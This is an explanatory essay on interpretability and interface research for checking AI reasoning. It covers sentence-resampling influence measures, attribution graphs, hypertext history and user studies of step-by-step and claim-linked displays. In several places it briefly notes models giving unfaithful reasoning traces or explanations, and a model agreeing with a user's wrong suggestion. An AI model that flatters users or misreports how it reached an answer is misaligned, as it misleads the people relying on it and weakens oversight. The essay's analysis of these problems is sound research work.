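A hint test examines one cause that the researchers planted. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) instead estimate how much each sentence of a trace influenced the answer. They have the model continue the trace 100 times from just before a sentence, where it usually writes a different one, and 100 times from just after the original sentence. If the two sets of runs end in different answers, the sentence influenced the answer.

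The measure is a sum over the possible answers:

importance = sum of p′ × ln(p′ ÷ p)

Here p is the share of runs that reach a given answer with the sentence in place, and p′ is the share that reach it when the model writes something else instead. The result, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the sentence makes no difference to these shares. Suppose that 90 percent of runs containing "Hubble was launched in 1992" end in 33 years and 10 percent in 35, and that without the sentence the shares are 20 and 80 percent. The sentence's importance is then 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.1), or about 1.36. If the model was going to agree with a user who had suggested 33 years, nearly all the runs would end in 33 with or without the sentence, and its importance would be close to zero, even though the premise graph could look the same as in the first case.

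The method is less suited to correcting a single date than this example suggests. Bogdan and colleagues compare embeddings to find and discard runs in which the replacement sentence means much the same as the original. "Hubble was launched in 1990" would probably count as too similar, even though that replacement would change the answer.

The method was tested on 20 traces by a fairly small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, from ten mathematics problems that the model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step influenced the answer more than sentences that did calculations. In one problem, the model must find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first works toward 20, allowing four binary digits for each of the five sixes. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs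 only three. In sentence 13 the model sets out a plan to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of runs that reach 19 rises sharply. An older method, which interrupts the trace and forces an immediate answer, misses the importance of this sentence because the model hasn't yet done the conversion.

A premise graph could miss it too, because such a graph links only checkable steps and this step is a plan. A dependency that GPT-5 infers from the text means that one step appears to use the content of another, whereas a measured influence means that the later text or the answer changed when the earlier sentence was absent. Bogdan and colleagues measured influence and also had GPT-4o list the earlier sentences that each sentence directly depends on.

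Inferring the links takes far less computation than measuring them. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences, so measuring every sentence in one of average length would take about 14,400 continuations, far too many to run while a reader waits. Bogdan and colleagues therefore display precomputed results. Their online interface shows more important sentences as larger circles, connects sentences that affect each other with dashed lines, and lets the reader compare the alternative continuations.

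The measured links between sentences also depend on the method used. Bogdan and colleagues blocked the model's access to one sentence while it processed the later ones, and recorded how its predictions changed. The results had an average correlation of only 0.20 with those from resampling. The researchers consider this substantial, given the noise and the fact that resampling also picks up indirect effects, but the two methods could still give a reader quite different graphs of the same trace.

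A low score doesn't prove an idea unimportant, either. *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that models often bring back an idea after a researcher removes it. If the model skipped the launch year but recalled it two sentences later, the answers would hardly change, and the year would seem unimportant. The paper's revised measure estimates a sentence's influence when its content never appears in the trace.

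### Graphs of the internal computation

Resampling examines only the text that goes into and comes out of a model. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to trace the computation in between. A single artificial neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for part of the network. The substitute consists of features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas.

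An attribution graph displays how these features contribute to one token of output for one prompt. A node is an active feature, a token of the prompt, a possible output or an error term for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. An edge is the direct effect of one node on another:

edge = activity of the first feature × strength of its connection to the second

A feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a second feature adds 1 to that feature's input, which is the sum of its incoming edges.

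Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Software prunes the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes while reducing the explained behaviour by 20 percent, but hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges often remain. Researchers then use an interactive interface to follow paths, label features and group related features by hand into "supernodes". The tidy diagrams in the published papers come from this grouping.

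In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a shortcut that bypasses Texas. To check the path through Texas in the original model, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The model had used Texas as an intermediate step without writing it down.

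Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even those capture only a small part of what the model does. The graphs also don't show what determines which earlier words the model draws on. They are hard to use on a reasoning trace because each graph explains one token, and the traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged about 4,200 tokens. Anthropic has released its tools publicly, and Neuronpedia, a website that hosts such graphs, describes replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations.

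### Checking an argument without knowing its origin

Whether a proof or calculation is correct doesn't depend on how someone came to write it. A reader can look up Hubble's launch date and do the subtraction without knowing anything about the model. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) develops this idea into formal conditions for accepting a claim without seeing inside the model. For questions whose answers can be verified this way, a premise graph that helps the reader check each step is useful even if the trace is unfaithful.

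Showing the steps only helps readers who can check them. Someone who can't tell whether a statement about triangular numbers is true has to trust the model on that step, so it matters whether the model worked the statement out or wrote it to support an answer it had already chosen. Developers have a similar problem because they can't check future answers in advance. They can confirm that one calculation is right, but if the model reached it by agreeing with the user, it may fail when a user is wrong.

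Some claims describe how the model reached its answer. If a model that ranks job applicants writes that it ignored their ages, no outside document can confirm this. To check the claim, an employer would have to change the ages and see whether the ranking changed.

Checking the content is also not enough when the answer depends on which arguments the model includes. Suppose a resident asks whether her county board should accept Afghan refugees, and the model reads her emails and gives four arguments against it. She could check all four against their sources and find nothing wrong, but a neighbour with different emails might have received four equally accurate arguments in favour. To find out whether her emails affected the answer, she would have to ask again without giving the model access to them.

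## How does a divided AI answer differ from an authored document?

In an authored document, someone chose each linked source for a reason and can usually answer questions about the choice. If the resident's neighbour had written his four arguments in a letter to the local paper, for example, she could ask him why he chose those and left out others, although he might not answer honestly. In a divided AI answer, software makes most of these choices, but the links can look the same on the screen.

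### Trails and transclusions

In *As We May Think* (1945), the American engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the memex, a desk that would store a person's books, letters and notes on microfilm. He thought library indexes were artificial, because a reader has to trace each item down through a series of subclasses and then start again for the next one. The owner of a memex could join two items directly by naming a trail, bringing up the items side by side and tapping a key. After that, he could call up either item from the other.

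Bush's example is a man who wants to know why the short Turkish bow was apparently better than the English longbow in the Crusades. He finds a sketchy encyclopedia article, links it to a passage in a history book and keeps adding items and comments. When he realises that the elasticity of the materials matters, he starts a side trail through physics textbooks and inserts a page of his own analysis. Years later, while talking to a friend about why people resist useful inventions, he remembers that the Europeans never adopted the Turkish bow. He copies the whole trail for the friend's memex, so the friend gets both the sources and a record of how the man connected them.

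Bush was happy to leave logic to machines, and he expected a device that would draw valid conclusions from a set of premises. He thought the creative part of such work was selecting the data and deciding what to do with them. In a divided AI answer, the AI also does much of the selecting.

Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext" for text that readers can move through in more than one order, wanted quotations to stay connected to their originals. *Xanalogical Structure, Needed Now More than Ever* (Nelson, 1999) describes the design of Project Xanadu, which he began in 1960. The design has two kinds of connection. A link joins two different things, such as a claim and a comment on it. A transclusion is a single passage that appears in several documents, with its origin visible in each.

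Xanadu gives every piece of text a permanent address when someone enters it, and a document is a list of these addresses. To quote NASA's sentence about the Hubble launch, an author adds the sentence's address, and the software fetches the words. The author can't miscopy the launch date, and a reader can go from the quotation to the paragraph it came from. Symbolic references, which fill in values from a table, apply a similar idea to AI text.

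Nelson also wanted writers to see these connections while they revised. Lines on the screen would run from old drafts to the new one, so a writer could tell where each passage came from and what they had not yet used. PaperTrail's red cards similarly show findings that an AI answer omitted.

Little of this reached ordinary users. Project Xanadu's *Visibly Connected Pages and Documents* describes OpenXanadu, a browser-based prototype from 2014 that shows the origins of quotations but no other links. Nelson had also promised that nothing in his system would be misquoted or out of context. The Electronic Labyrinth, an online guide to hypertext, questions his reasoning, and the promise about context goes too far, because an author can still choose a fragment that misleads anyone who doesn't open the original.

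### Five points of comparison

A divided AI answer differs from an authored document in who selects the evidence. The man with the memex had dozens of possibly relevant books and judged for himself which ones were relevant. In a typical AI answer, a search program ranks passages by how well they match the question or claim, and a model chooses among the results. A person who wants to confirm Hubble's launch date would probably go to NASA, which launched it. A program that ranks by similarity could rank a hobbyist's page with the wrong date, 1992, above NASA's because its wording is closer to the false claim being checked. The reader also loses a part in the selection. Someone with a list of search results decides which ones to open, but dialogue with language models is rapidly displacing such lists, according to an abstract in *HT Adjunct '25* (2025), a collection from a hypertext conference.

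An author usually reads sources before making a claim, whereas an AI system may look for them afterwards. Bush's reader learned about elasticity from textbooks before writing his analysis, so what he read could change his mind. Someone who reads NASA's article before writing about Hubble will probably not give the wrong date, 1992. If a model writes 1992 from memory and software then searches for evidence, the article can't prevent the error, and a checker has to notice the contradiction. Systems that retrieve passages first are closer to the authored case because the model's input includes the correct date, although the model may still not use it.

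A printed book has the same text for every reader, but a chatbot's answer can change from one request to the next, as the birth years in RELIC did. The extractor may then divide the new answer differently. If a reader tells a colleague that the third claim about Hubble is wrong, and the colleague asks the same question instead of opening a saved copy, the third claim she sees may be a different one, such as a claim about the telescope's mirror.

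Saving an AI answer keeps its text fixed for one conversation, and authored pages change too. Nelson complains that links on the web break and that the web keeps no proper record of revisions. Some authors want their text to vary. Millard (2025), who compares the arrival of hypertext and generative AI, recalls the idea of a text with several approved versions for different readers. Unlike those versions, a chatbot's next answer may contain a sentence that nobody has read or approved.

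**Who answers for an error?** If NASA published the wrong launch date, a reader could write to the editors, and their correction would reach everyone who opened the page later. A user who corrects a chatbot changes that conversation, but the next user may get the same wrong date. The company that runs the chatbot may be responsible for the harm, and it can change the model or the search. But nobody there chose the passage cited for the date, so nobody there can explain the choice as an author could.

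The user can ask the chatbot to explain its answer, but the explanation may be no more faithful than a reasoning trace. It is also unclear who would be answering. Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, distinguishes a model from the characters it simulates, such as the helpful assistant that talks to ChatGPT users. In his view, only the characters can usefully be described in human terms. An apology from the assistant would then be part of the simulation and wouldn't commit anyone to fixing the error.

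**Do order and emphasis express a judgement?** Nelson calls documents "information packages with points of view". An author who opens an article about Hubble with its faulty mirror, and leaves the photographs until the end, is telling readers what matters most. Bush gives the example of a historian who adds a "skip trail" that stops only at the most important items in a long chronology. The order of a model's answer can be informative too, because models learn from text in which people often put important things first. But the order may also come from the wording of the question or from a standard template, and the reader can't tell which. Dividing the answer removes more of the emphasis. A list of claims presents the mirror that blurred Hubble's early pictures in the same way as the name of the shuttle that carried it. ReasonDiag can filter steps by how many others depend on them, but this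 isn't a reliable measure of importance, because a minor fact can support many steps.

### Careless footnotes

Authors don't always fit this description. A researcher may copy a reference from another paper without opening it, write a paragraph from memory and search for a citation afterward, or add citations because a reviewer asked for them. Those links would then come about in the same way as links that software finds after a model has finished writing. On this view, an authored document and a divided answer differ only in degree.

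The objection is right about the selection of evidence and the order of work. A careless author can differ more from a conscientious one than from a chatbot. Software even has some advantages. It can check the last claim in a long answer as thoroughly as the first, and Attribution Gradients looks for passages that contradict a claim, which an author arguing for a position might leave out. The other differences are also smaller in practice, since a user can save an answer and an inattentive author can put paragraphs in almost any order.

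The objection is weaker on responsibility. A researcher who cites a paper she hasn't read breaks a rule her readers expect her to follow. They can criticise her, and a journal can make her publish a correction. When software attaches a page to a claim that a model wrote from memory, it may be working as its developers intended, so the reader shouldn't assume that anyone promised to read the page.

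How a link came to be attached to a claim matters most to readers who don't open the link, because they are relying on whatever care went into choosing it, but it doesn't change whether the linked passage supports the claim.

### Between the two

Many documents combine human and automatic work. Four cases show how the five points can separate:

| Document | Who selects the evidence | Source before claim? | Stable? | Who answers for errors | Judgement in the order |
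|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI draft that a person edits | Software, then the editor if they check it | Sometimes | Once published | The person who signs it | The editor's, where they changed it |
| Human text that software divides | The author | Usually | The text is, but the units may change | The author for the text, the developer for the units | In the text, but often lost in the list |
| Nanopublication | The person or program that made it | The record may show this | Yes | The named creator | Little, because each claim stands alone |
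| Argument map | The person who drew it | Usually | Once saved | The person who drew it | In what supports what |

Milička's paper is an edited AI draft. He explains how Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped him write it, and admits that the model's text was more persuasive than anything he could write as a non-native speaker. The paper has his name and email address on it, so a reader who finds a mistake knows whom to ask. A name on a paper identifies who is responsible for it but doesn't show how much that person checked. To encourage checking, InkSync, an editor that Sarkar and colleagues describe, highlights AI-written text that appears to contain new information and prompts the user to verify it, for example with a web search. A user in a hurry could presumably dismiss the prompts and sign the text anyway.

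When software divides a text that a person wrote, the author is responsible only for the original sentence. If a doctor writes that a drug is safe for some patients and the software extracts the claim without "for some patients", the doctor isn't responsible for the altered claim. Software can also label the citations that an author made. Scite, another tool that Sarkar and colleagues mention, aims to show whether a scientific paper cites another in support of it or against it. The label is the software's interpretation of why the author cited the paper.

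A nanopublication is a single claim published as data. Its three main parts are the assertion, its provenance and the publication information. For example, the assertion could be that Hubble launched on April 24, 1990. The provenance would record the claim's source, such as NASA's anniversary article, and how the creator obtained it. The publication information would give the nanopublication's creator and date. Other researchers can cite the claim without citing a whole paper, much as Nelson wanted authors to point to a single passage.

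A divided AI answer could be stored as nanopublications, which would give each claim a fixed identity and a named creator. But the format wouldn't establish that anyone had judged the claim. A program can generate thousands of nanopublications from a collection of papers, and the named creator may be someone who ran the program without reading its output. A reader has to rely on the provenance's description of the method, which may be inaccurate.

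Argument maps show why the evidence is supposed to support a claim. Many use a scheme by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into a claim, its grounds and a warrant, the assumption that lets someone move from the grounds to the claim. The scheme also has optional places for support for the warrant, for how certain the claim is and for exceptions. Sarkar and colleagues propose it as a starting point for their support relations. Their example about the company Acme would look like this:

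- Grounds: the report gives the company's total revenue as $847.2 million.
- Warrant: a person who asks about "revenue" means total revenue.
- Claim: the company's revenue was $847.2 million.

Sarkar and colleagues asked four commercial systems a question about revenue. One repeated the figure, one quoted the words around it, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote a paraphrase that relied on an assumption it didn't state. Someone who draws an argument map has to write such an assumption down, so a reader can reject it.

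A premise graph has no place for a warrant. The line from Hubble's launch date to the subtraction records only that the calculation uses the date. A developer could ask a model to add the missing warrants, which might help readers find weak steps. But an added warrant may not be what led the model to write the step. When a person maps her own argument, a reader can ask her whether the warrant is what she had in mind.

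### What readers of hypertext find hard

Researchers studied how people read linked text decades before anyone divided an AI answer. Jeff Conklin's 1987 survey named two problems that later work kept returning to, disorientation and cognitive overhead. The Electronic Labyrinth's *Disorientation* quotes his definition of disorientation as a tendency to lose one's "sense of location and direction" in a document without a fixed order. Its *Cognitive Overhead* describes cognitive overhead as the extra effort of keeping several tasks or trails going at once.

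The two problems have different causes. Readers get lost partly because they can't see how large the document is or how its author arranged it. *The impact of skim reading and navigation when reading hyperlinks on the web* contrasts this with books, which have familiar aids such as contents pages and indexes. Overhead comes from having to decide at every link whether to follow it now, come back later or ignore it. DeStefano and LeFevre (2007) reviewed the experiments on this and concluded that many features of hypertext add to readers' mental load and may demand more working memory than readers have. They also predicted that more links on a page would make learning harder. *Pupil Dilation and EEG Alpha Frequency Band Power Reveal Load on Executive Functions* later measured pupil size and brain activity, and reported extra load when readers had to select links.

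More recent work suggests that the effect depends on the reader and the design. *Desafíos de la Comprensión Lectora Frente al Hipertexto en Adultos* (Fuentes Cuiñas, 2024) reviewed 17 studies of adults without reading difficulties, some of which found that hypertext harmed comprehension. Readers who knew little about the subject were more likely to get lost, and navigation aids reduced the harm that networks of links did to inexperienced readers. One study found that working memory helped explain how well people understood hypertext, but another couldn't confirm it. The option to underline text hurt readers in one experiment, while highlighting helped readers concentrate in another. With so few studies and so many designs, it's hard to say which features caused the differences.

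The review reports that participants who more often followed links to conflicting statements in other documents were also better at detecting the conflicts. This may be because careful readers both open links and notice conflicts, so adding provenance links wouldn't necessarily make anyone more careful.

Links also affect where people look. *The impact of hyperlinks on reading text* (Fitzsimmons, Weal and Drieghe, 2019) reports three eye-tracking experiments. In the first, thirty people read sentences with one word that could be coloured. They skipped the word 27 percent of the time when it was black, 14 percent when it was blue and 8 percent when it was red. Colour generally didn't make them look longer at the word on first reading, except when it was a faint grey. In the second experiment, several words in each sentence were coloured, and colour no longer reduced skipping. In the third,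 people read web-like passages and tended to reread sentences where an uncommon word was linked. Fitzsimmons and colleagues think readers take a link as a sign that something is important.

Marking too much of a text can remove the benefit of marking any of it. Fitzsimmons and colleagues describe an experiment by Lorch, Lorch and Klusewitz, who tested people's memory for particular sentences in a four-page text. People recalled those sentences better when they were underlined, but not when half of the other sentences were underlined too.

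Some of this probably applies to generated units too. Disorientation and overhead have both come up in small tests, through a complaint about ReasonDiag's overlapping lines and the constant pauses in Hippo's early prototype, but the evidence is limited to what participants and designers reported. The link between prior knowledge and getting lost is a particular concern because people often ask chatbots about subjects they don't know, which also makes it harder for them to notice when a navigation aid is wrong. A chapter heading reflects the author's plan for the chapter, but ReasonDiag's section summaries are GPT-5's interpretation of another model's text.

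ReasonDiag flagged more than 120 of the 150 checkable sentences in one trace, which is heavier marking than Lorch and colleagues used. The results on marking suggest testing an interface that marks only the few most doubtful claims. This might direct attention better, but it could also make the unmarked claims look safe. The user studies described so far compared whole interfaces, so they can't show how much marking is too much. They also don't show whether readers treat a link that software added as a sign of importance, as people seem to do with links on the web.

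A larger obstacle to applying the older research is that most of it measured whether people understood or remembered a text, and assumed the text was correct. Someone checking an AI answer has to find its errors. A reader could understand and remember the Hubble sentence perfectly without noticing that its launch date, 1992, is wrong.

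## Do step-by-step views help people find errors in reasoning?

In one experiment, readers found more planted errors when they could go through a solution in steps. A later experiment, which used a model's own mistakes, showed no such benefit. Both used short solutions to school mathematics problems. For long reasoning traces, most of the evidence is what people said about the tools after trying them.

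### Ten solutions, nine of them wrong

Zhou and colleagues recruited 129 undergraduates from two American universities and randomly assigned each to one of four formats: plain text, iCoT (one step at a time), iPoT (lines resembling code) or iGraph (a linked diagram). They excluded four people who averaged less than 20 or more than 400 seconds per solution, leaving 125, about 31 per format.

Each student checked ten solutions in a classroom, with no time limit. One solution was correct, and the other nine each had a different type of planted error, such as a wrong calculation, a confused unit or a missing step. Students judged each solution and named the faulty step if they thought there was one. They couldn't change an answer afterwards.

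| Format | Judged correctly | Located the faulty step | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| iCoT | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| iPoT | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| iGraph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Participants did significantly better at judging and locating with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text, though the iCoT result was barely significant (p = 0.047 for judging). No two formats differed significantly in time. Of the nine planted errors, the average participant would have located about 7.7 with iGraph and about 5.9 with plain text.

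The problems were meant for children aged about 8 to 14, and every participant had taken mathematics beyond high school. Zhou and colleagues defend this choice by comparing the students to programmers who review someone else's code, since checking a solution is a different skill from producing one. But a student who can solve the problem in her head can compare her answer with the model's and then look for where the two differ. People who ask a chatbot a question because they can't answer it themselves can't check its reasoning this way.

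### A score that rewards suspicion

A student who marked every solution incorrect would have scored 90 percent, which is higher than the average in any of the four groups. The students were evidently not doing this, but the mix of solutions still distorts the score. An interface that merely made people more suspicious would raise scores, because nine in ten solutions were incorrect.

Two imaginary readers show how much the mix of correct and faulty solutions matters. The careful reader rejects 80 percent of faulty solutions and no correct ones, while the suspicious reader rejects 90 percent of faulty solutions and half of the correct ones.

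| Share of solutions that are faulty | Careful reader's score | Suspicious reader's score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (the experiment) | 82% | 86% |
| 50% | 90% | 70% |
| 6% | 99% | 52% |

The error rate in the last row is close to the rate of major errors reported for GPT-5.2's responses. At that rate, the suspicious reader would be nearly useless as a checker, even though she would have done better in the experiment.

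Each student saw nine faulty solutions and one correct one, so the experiment has only about 31 judgements per format for estimating false alarms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance, but argue that a balanced set with all nine error types would have needed 18 solutions and tired the participants. They could have kept to ten solutions, five faulty and five correct, by showing different error types to different participants.

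Accuracy at finding the wrong step is more informative than accuracy at judging whether a solution is correct, because suspicion alone doesn't help a student much in finding the step. The solutions had four to seven steps, so a student who rejected every solution and guessed a step would have been right 14 to 25 percent of the time. The text group found the wrong step 66.1 percent of the time, and iGraph's 19-point lead over that group is hard to explain by guessing. The text group was about seven points more accurate at judging solutions than at finding the wrong step, while iGraph's two figures were almost the same. Some text readers may have sensed that a solution was wrong without knowing where, or rejected it for the wrong reason.

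### Buttons, panels and colours

The other three formats had a summary panel and coloured variables, which the plain-text page lacked. Because these formats differed from plain text in several ways at once, the experiment can't show that moving between steps was the change that helped.

Participants' judging accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, even though a diagram, a list of pseudo-code and a set of sentences with forward and back buttons present reasoning very differently. Any benefit may therefore come from the features the formats share, which are the panel, the summary and the colours. The groups of 31 may also have been too small to reveal a difference between formats.

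If the summary panel was responsible for the benefit, it should have helped most with errors that misquote the problem, such as a wrong tile size in the bathroom problem. Zhou and colleagues compared the formats on each of the nine error types and found no significant difference for any of them, which they take to mean that the benefit is general. But each student gave only one answer per type, so the comparison could easily have missed a real difference and supports neither view.

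The students' opinions of the features don't settle the question either. In the iGraph group, 97 percent gave a neutral or positive rating to seeing one step at a time, and 85 percent to the side panel. Counting neutral answers inflates both figures. Everyone in the group also had both features, so no one could compare a page with the panel to one without it. A fifth group that read ordinary text beside the same coloured summary would have answered the question directly.

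The printed statistics also contain mistakes. Zhou and colleagues compared the four formats with a Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks all the participants and compares the ranks across groups. They report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 and p = 0.004, for judging, localisation and time. Three different outcomes would hardly ever match so exactly, and the result is least believable for time, where the averages differ by at most seven seconds and individual times vary by about 40 seconds. One follow-up test on localisation has a U value of 300.8, which is impossible because U counts pairs of participants, with half a point for a tie, and so must end in .0 or .5. These look like errors in copying or reporting, and they don't make the averages wrong. Someone should still rerun the tests on the raw data before anyone relies on the p-values.

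### A model's own mistakes

Researchers who plant errors know where each one is, but they also determine what kind of error people look for. In the bathroom problem, changing one multiplication puts a wrong number in an otherwise correct solution, and a reader who repeats the arithmetic will find it. A model's own error may be a misreading of the question that all the later steps are consistent with, so repeating the arithmetic would not reveal it.

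Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested an interactive format on errors of this kind. The problems came from GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems that Zhou and colleagues also used. Each participant saw two problems that Llama 3.3 70B had solved correctly and two that it had got wrong, so someone who answered "incorrect" every time would score 50 percent.

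The interface divides a solution into self-contained steps, each with a goal, its premises and a partial result. Clicking part of a step highlights everything it depends on. A reader who finds a mistake can comment on that step, and the model keeps the earlier steps and rewrites the rest. Of the 80 people in the final sample, all recruited online, 37 used this interface and 43 read ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

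People rated the linked steps as more useful than plain reasoning (5.83 against 5.43 out of 7) and easier to use (6.09 against 5.69). Both differences were significant. But people judged 62 percent of the answers correctly with the linked steps and 68 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

The published standard errors for this null result imply a 95 percent interval from about 17 points worse to about 5 points better. That range excludes the 7 to 12 point gains in judging that Zhou and colleagues reported. The two experiments differ in too many ways for one to refute the other, but the gain clearly doesn't carry over to every set of linked steps.

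Participants with linked steps were also no better at correcting the errors. Among those who recognised at least one mistake, Schröppel found that feedback led to a right answer 36 percent of the time with linked steps and 60 percent with plain reasoning, again not a significant difference. Only 13 of the 37 people with linked steps recognised at least one of the two wrong answers, compared with 24 of the 43 with plain reasoning. A simple comparison of those shares gives a p-value of about 0.06, so this difference may also be due to chance, but it favours plain reasoning.

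One possible reason is length, because self-contained steps repeat the context they need. The model's output, including hidden tags used by the software, was about three times as long as ordinary reasoning. Schröppel suggests that the extra reading may have cancelled out the benefit of the structure. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and structure, because the groups' solutions differed in wording as well as layout. The errors were also probably harder to find than usual, since the model solved about 95 percent of the test problems and the ones it failed are unlikely to have been typical.

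### Structure and false alarms

A format with more visible structure can also lead people to see errors that aren't there. For *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 answer arithmetic, logic and factual questions under six prompts, which produced six styles of explanation averaging about four steps. Fifty people each read explanations of one problem in all six styles and looked for errors that the researchers had planted in some of the explanations.

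| Style of explanation | Located the planted error | False alarms on correct reasoning | Preferred overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step text | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| Sub-questions answered in order | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| Most common answer from five attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| Plan, then solution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Template filled in for the problem | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

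The plain text did best on both measures of checking. More people preferred the style with a plan, but they located far fewer errors in it. Participants most often chose the sub-questions as the style that made errors easiest to locate. In that style they did locate 90.5 percent of the errors, but they also flagged correct reasoning as wrong most often.

These percentages come from only 50 judgements per style, one from each participant, split between correct and faulty versions. The false-alarm rates fit counts of 2 in 26 for the plain text and 5 in 24 for the sub-questions, a difference of three people. Lim and colleagues also planted errors in the factual problems in only two styles, the sub-questions and the template, so the localisation figures don't all cover the same kinds of problem. Because everyone read the same problem six times, a person who had just seen a correct version could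 spot a changed number by comparison. That may be why plain text did so much better here than in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, where the figure was 66.1 percent.

The result is evidence against the assumption that dividing reasoning into labelled parts makes it easier to check. None of the six styles had buttons, links or a diagram, so it is only indirect evidence about interfaces like iGraph. People's agreement on which step led most directly to the answer was low for every style, and lower for the plan and the template than for plain text.

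### Ratings of Hippo and ReasonDiag

Pang and colleagues compared Hippo, the editable tree of topics, with a page where people could edit the same kind of reasoning as ordinary text. Sixteen people used both, in varying order. The text page was a fair baseline because it was also editable, and a read-only page would have given people less control.

On a seven-point scale, the average rating for control rose from 4.19 with text to 5.75 with Hippo, and the average rating for making sense of the reasoning rose from 5.19 to 6.44. With Hippo, people also reported being more aware of the model's assumptions (6.25, compared with 4.69 with text) and more confident in their decision (6.06, compared with 5.06). The difference in confidence has a p-value of 0.049, so it would not be significant after correcting for the nine ratings that Pang and colleagues tested. Ratings for insight, satisfaction and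 caution didn't differ significantly.

The abstract states that Hippo lets users quickly identify and interrupt erroneous generations, but the comparison didn't measure this. Participants considered dilemmas such as whether to take over the finances of parents who are losing their memory and don't want help. These dilemmas have no answer key, so nobody could score whether participants found errors. For the same reason, the rise in confidence could be good or bad. Seven people felt more cautious about the final answer after using Hippo, and seven felt less cautious. One who felt less cautious said she trusted the answer to reflect her feedback because she had spent more time on the reasoning.

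The participants also edited less than the design might suggest. They all answered the questions that appeared when Hippo paused, but they rarely changed other nodes while the tree was growing. One person using the text page knew that editing was possible but didn't know where to start. So the questions may have engaged people more than the tree did.

ReasonDiag, which displays a premise graph with automatic error flags, is closer to a tool for finding mistakes. Chen and colleagues interviewed 16 people from a local university, most of whom used reasoning models almost daily. In sessions of about 50 minutes, participants took a guided tour, explored the system freely and diagnosed two reasoning traces, one in mathematics and one about baseball statistics. They rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps, 6.06 for diagnosing errors and 6.00 for judging whether an answer was correct.

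The displays' lowest rating was 5.44, for how clearly the overview showed errors spreading from step to step. The crossing links that participants complained about may be part of the reason. Chen and colleagues also noticed that when a trace contained a false fact and the system displayed evidence against it, people could explain the problem at once. Subtle errors of logic took longer to explain, because people had to reconstruct the argument and sometimes needed knowledge of the subject.

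Chen and colleagues write that ReasonDiag helps people find errors "compared to reading plain texts alone", but their interviews had no group that read plain text. They reported ratings and comments, not how many errors people found, and an average rating of 6.25 is compatible with almost any success rate. Even a count of errors would have needed a comparison. If 12 of the 16 participants had found the main error, that would suggest ReasonDiag helped if only 4 of 16 text readers could do the same, but not if 14 could.

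Ratings are also unreliable when the task is to find mistakes, because people don't know about the ones they miss. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that when people judged flawed chains of reasoning, those who noticed the flaw trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as people do when the reasoning is sound. A user who overlooks half the errors in a trace may therefore be satisfied and rate the interface highly. Schröppel's participants rated the interactive version as more useful but judged answers no better with it, so ratings alone would have made that experiment look like a success.

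### From five steps to a hundred

The fastest format in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues saved only about seven seconds, possibly because people can read all of a five-step explanation and an interface can't save them much reading. People skip parts of a 150-sentence trace, so a good overview could help much more there, but a misleading one could also do more harm.

*ReTrace* (2025) describes a controlled study of two ways to display traces from models trained to reason at length. One display arranges the reasoning along a timeline, and the other uses nested blocks that fill the available space. With either display, people understood the reasoning more accurately than with the raw text, and reported less effort. Because the study measured what people understood, it is better evidence than a satisfaction survey, but it doesn't show that either display helps people find errors.

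Some errors, such as omissions, may stay hidden however well the display works, because a graph of what the model wrote has no node for what it left out. Omissions were the hardest flaws to detect in *Critical or Compliant?*. Even in the short solutions used by Zhou and colleagues, a student who noticed a missing step had to report it by naming a step that was there.

A fair test of a system like ReasonDiag would also have to separate the effect of the graph from that of the automatic flags. One group could read the text, another could use the graph without flags, and a third could use both. The traces should include some with the model's own errors and some with none, so that the researchers can count false alarms. The third group would probably find more of the errors that the software had flagged. It would be more revealing to compare the groups on the errors the software had missed, which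 were about a fifth of the total in the detection test by Chen and colleagues. If people with flags found fewer of those than people reading plain text, that would suggest the flags made them check unflagged steps less carefully.

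## Do claim-level links help people accept right answers and reject wrong ones?

Two experiments from 2026 gave professionals AI answers divided into linked claims and asked how much they trusted the AI. Trust more than doubled in one and fell in the other.

In a trial on cancer treatment, Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026) collected 7,476 trust ratings from 356 clinicians (*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations for Oncology*). At baseline, 26.9 percent of the clinicians expressed trust in the AI's recommendations. This rose to 66.5 percent when the interface divided each recommendation into claims and linked the claims to treatment guidelines. The effect was large, at 0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for more traditional ways of explaining a recommendation.

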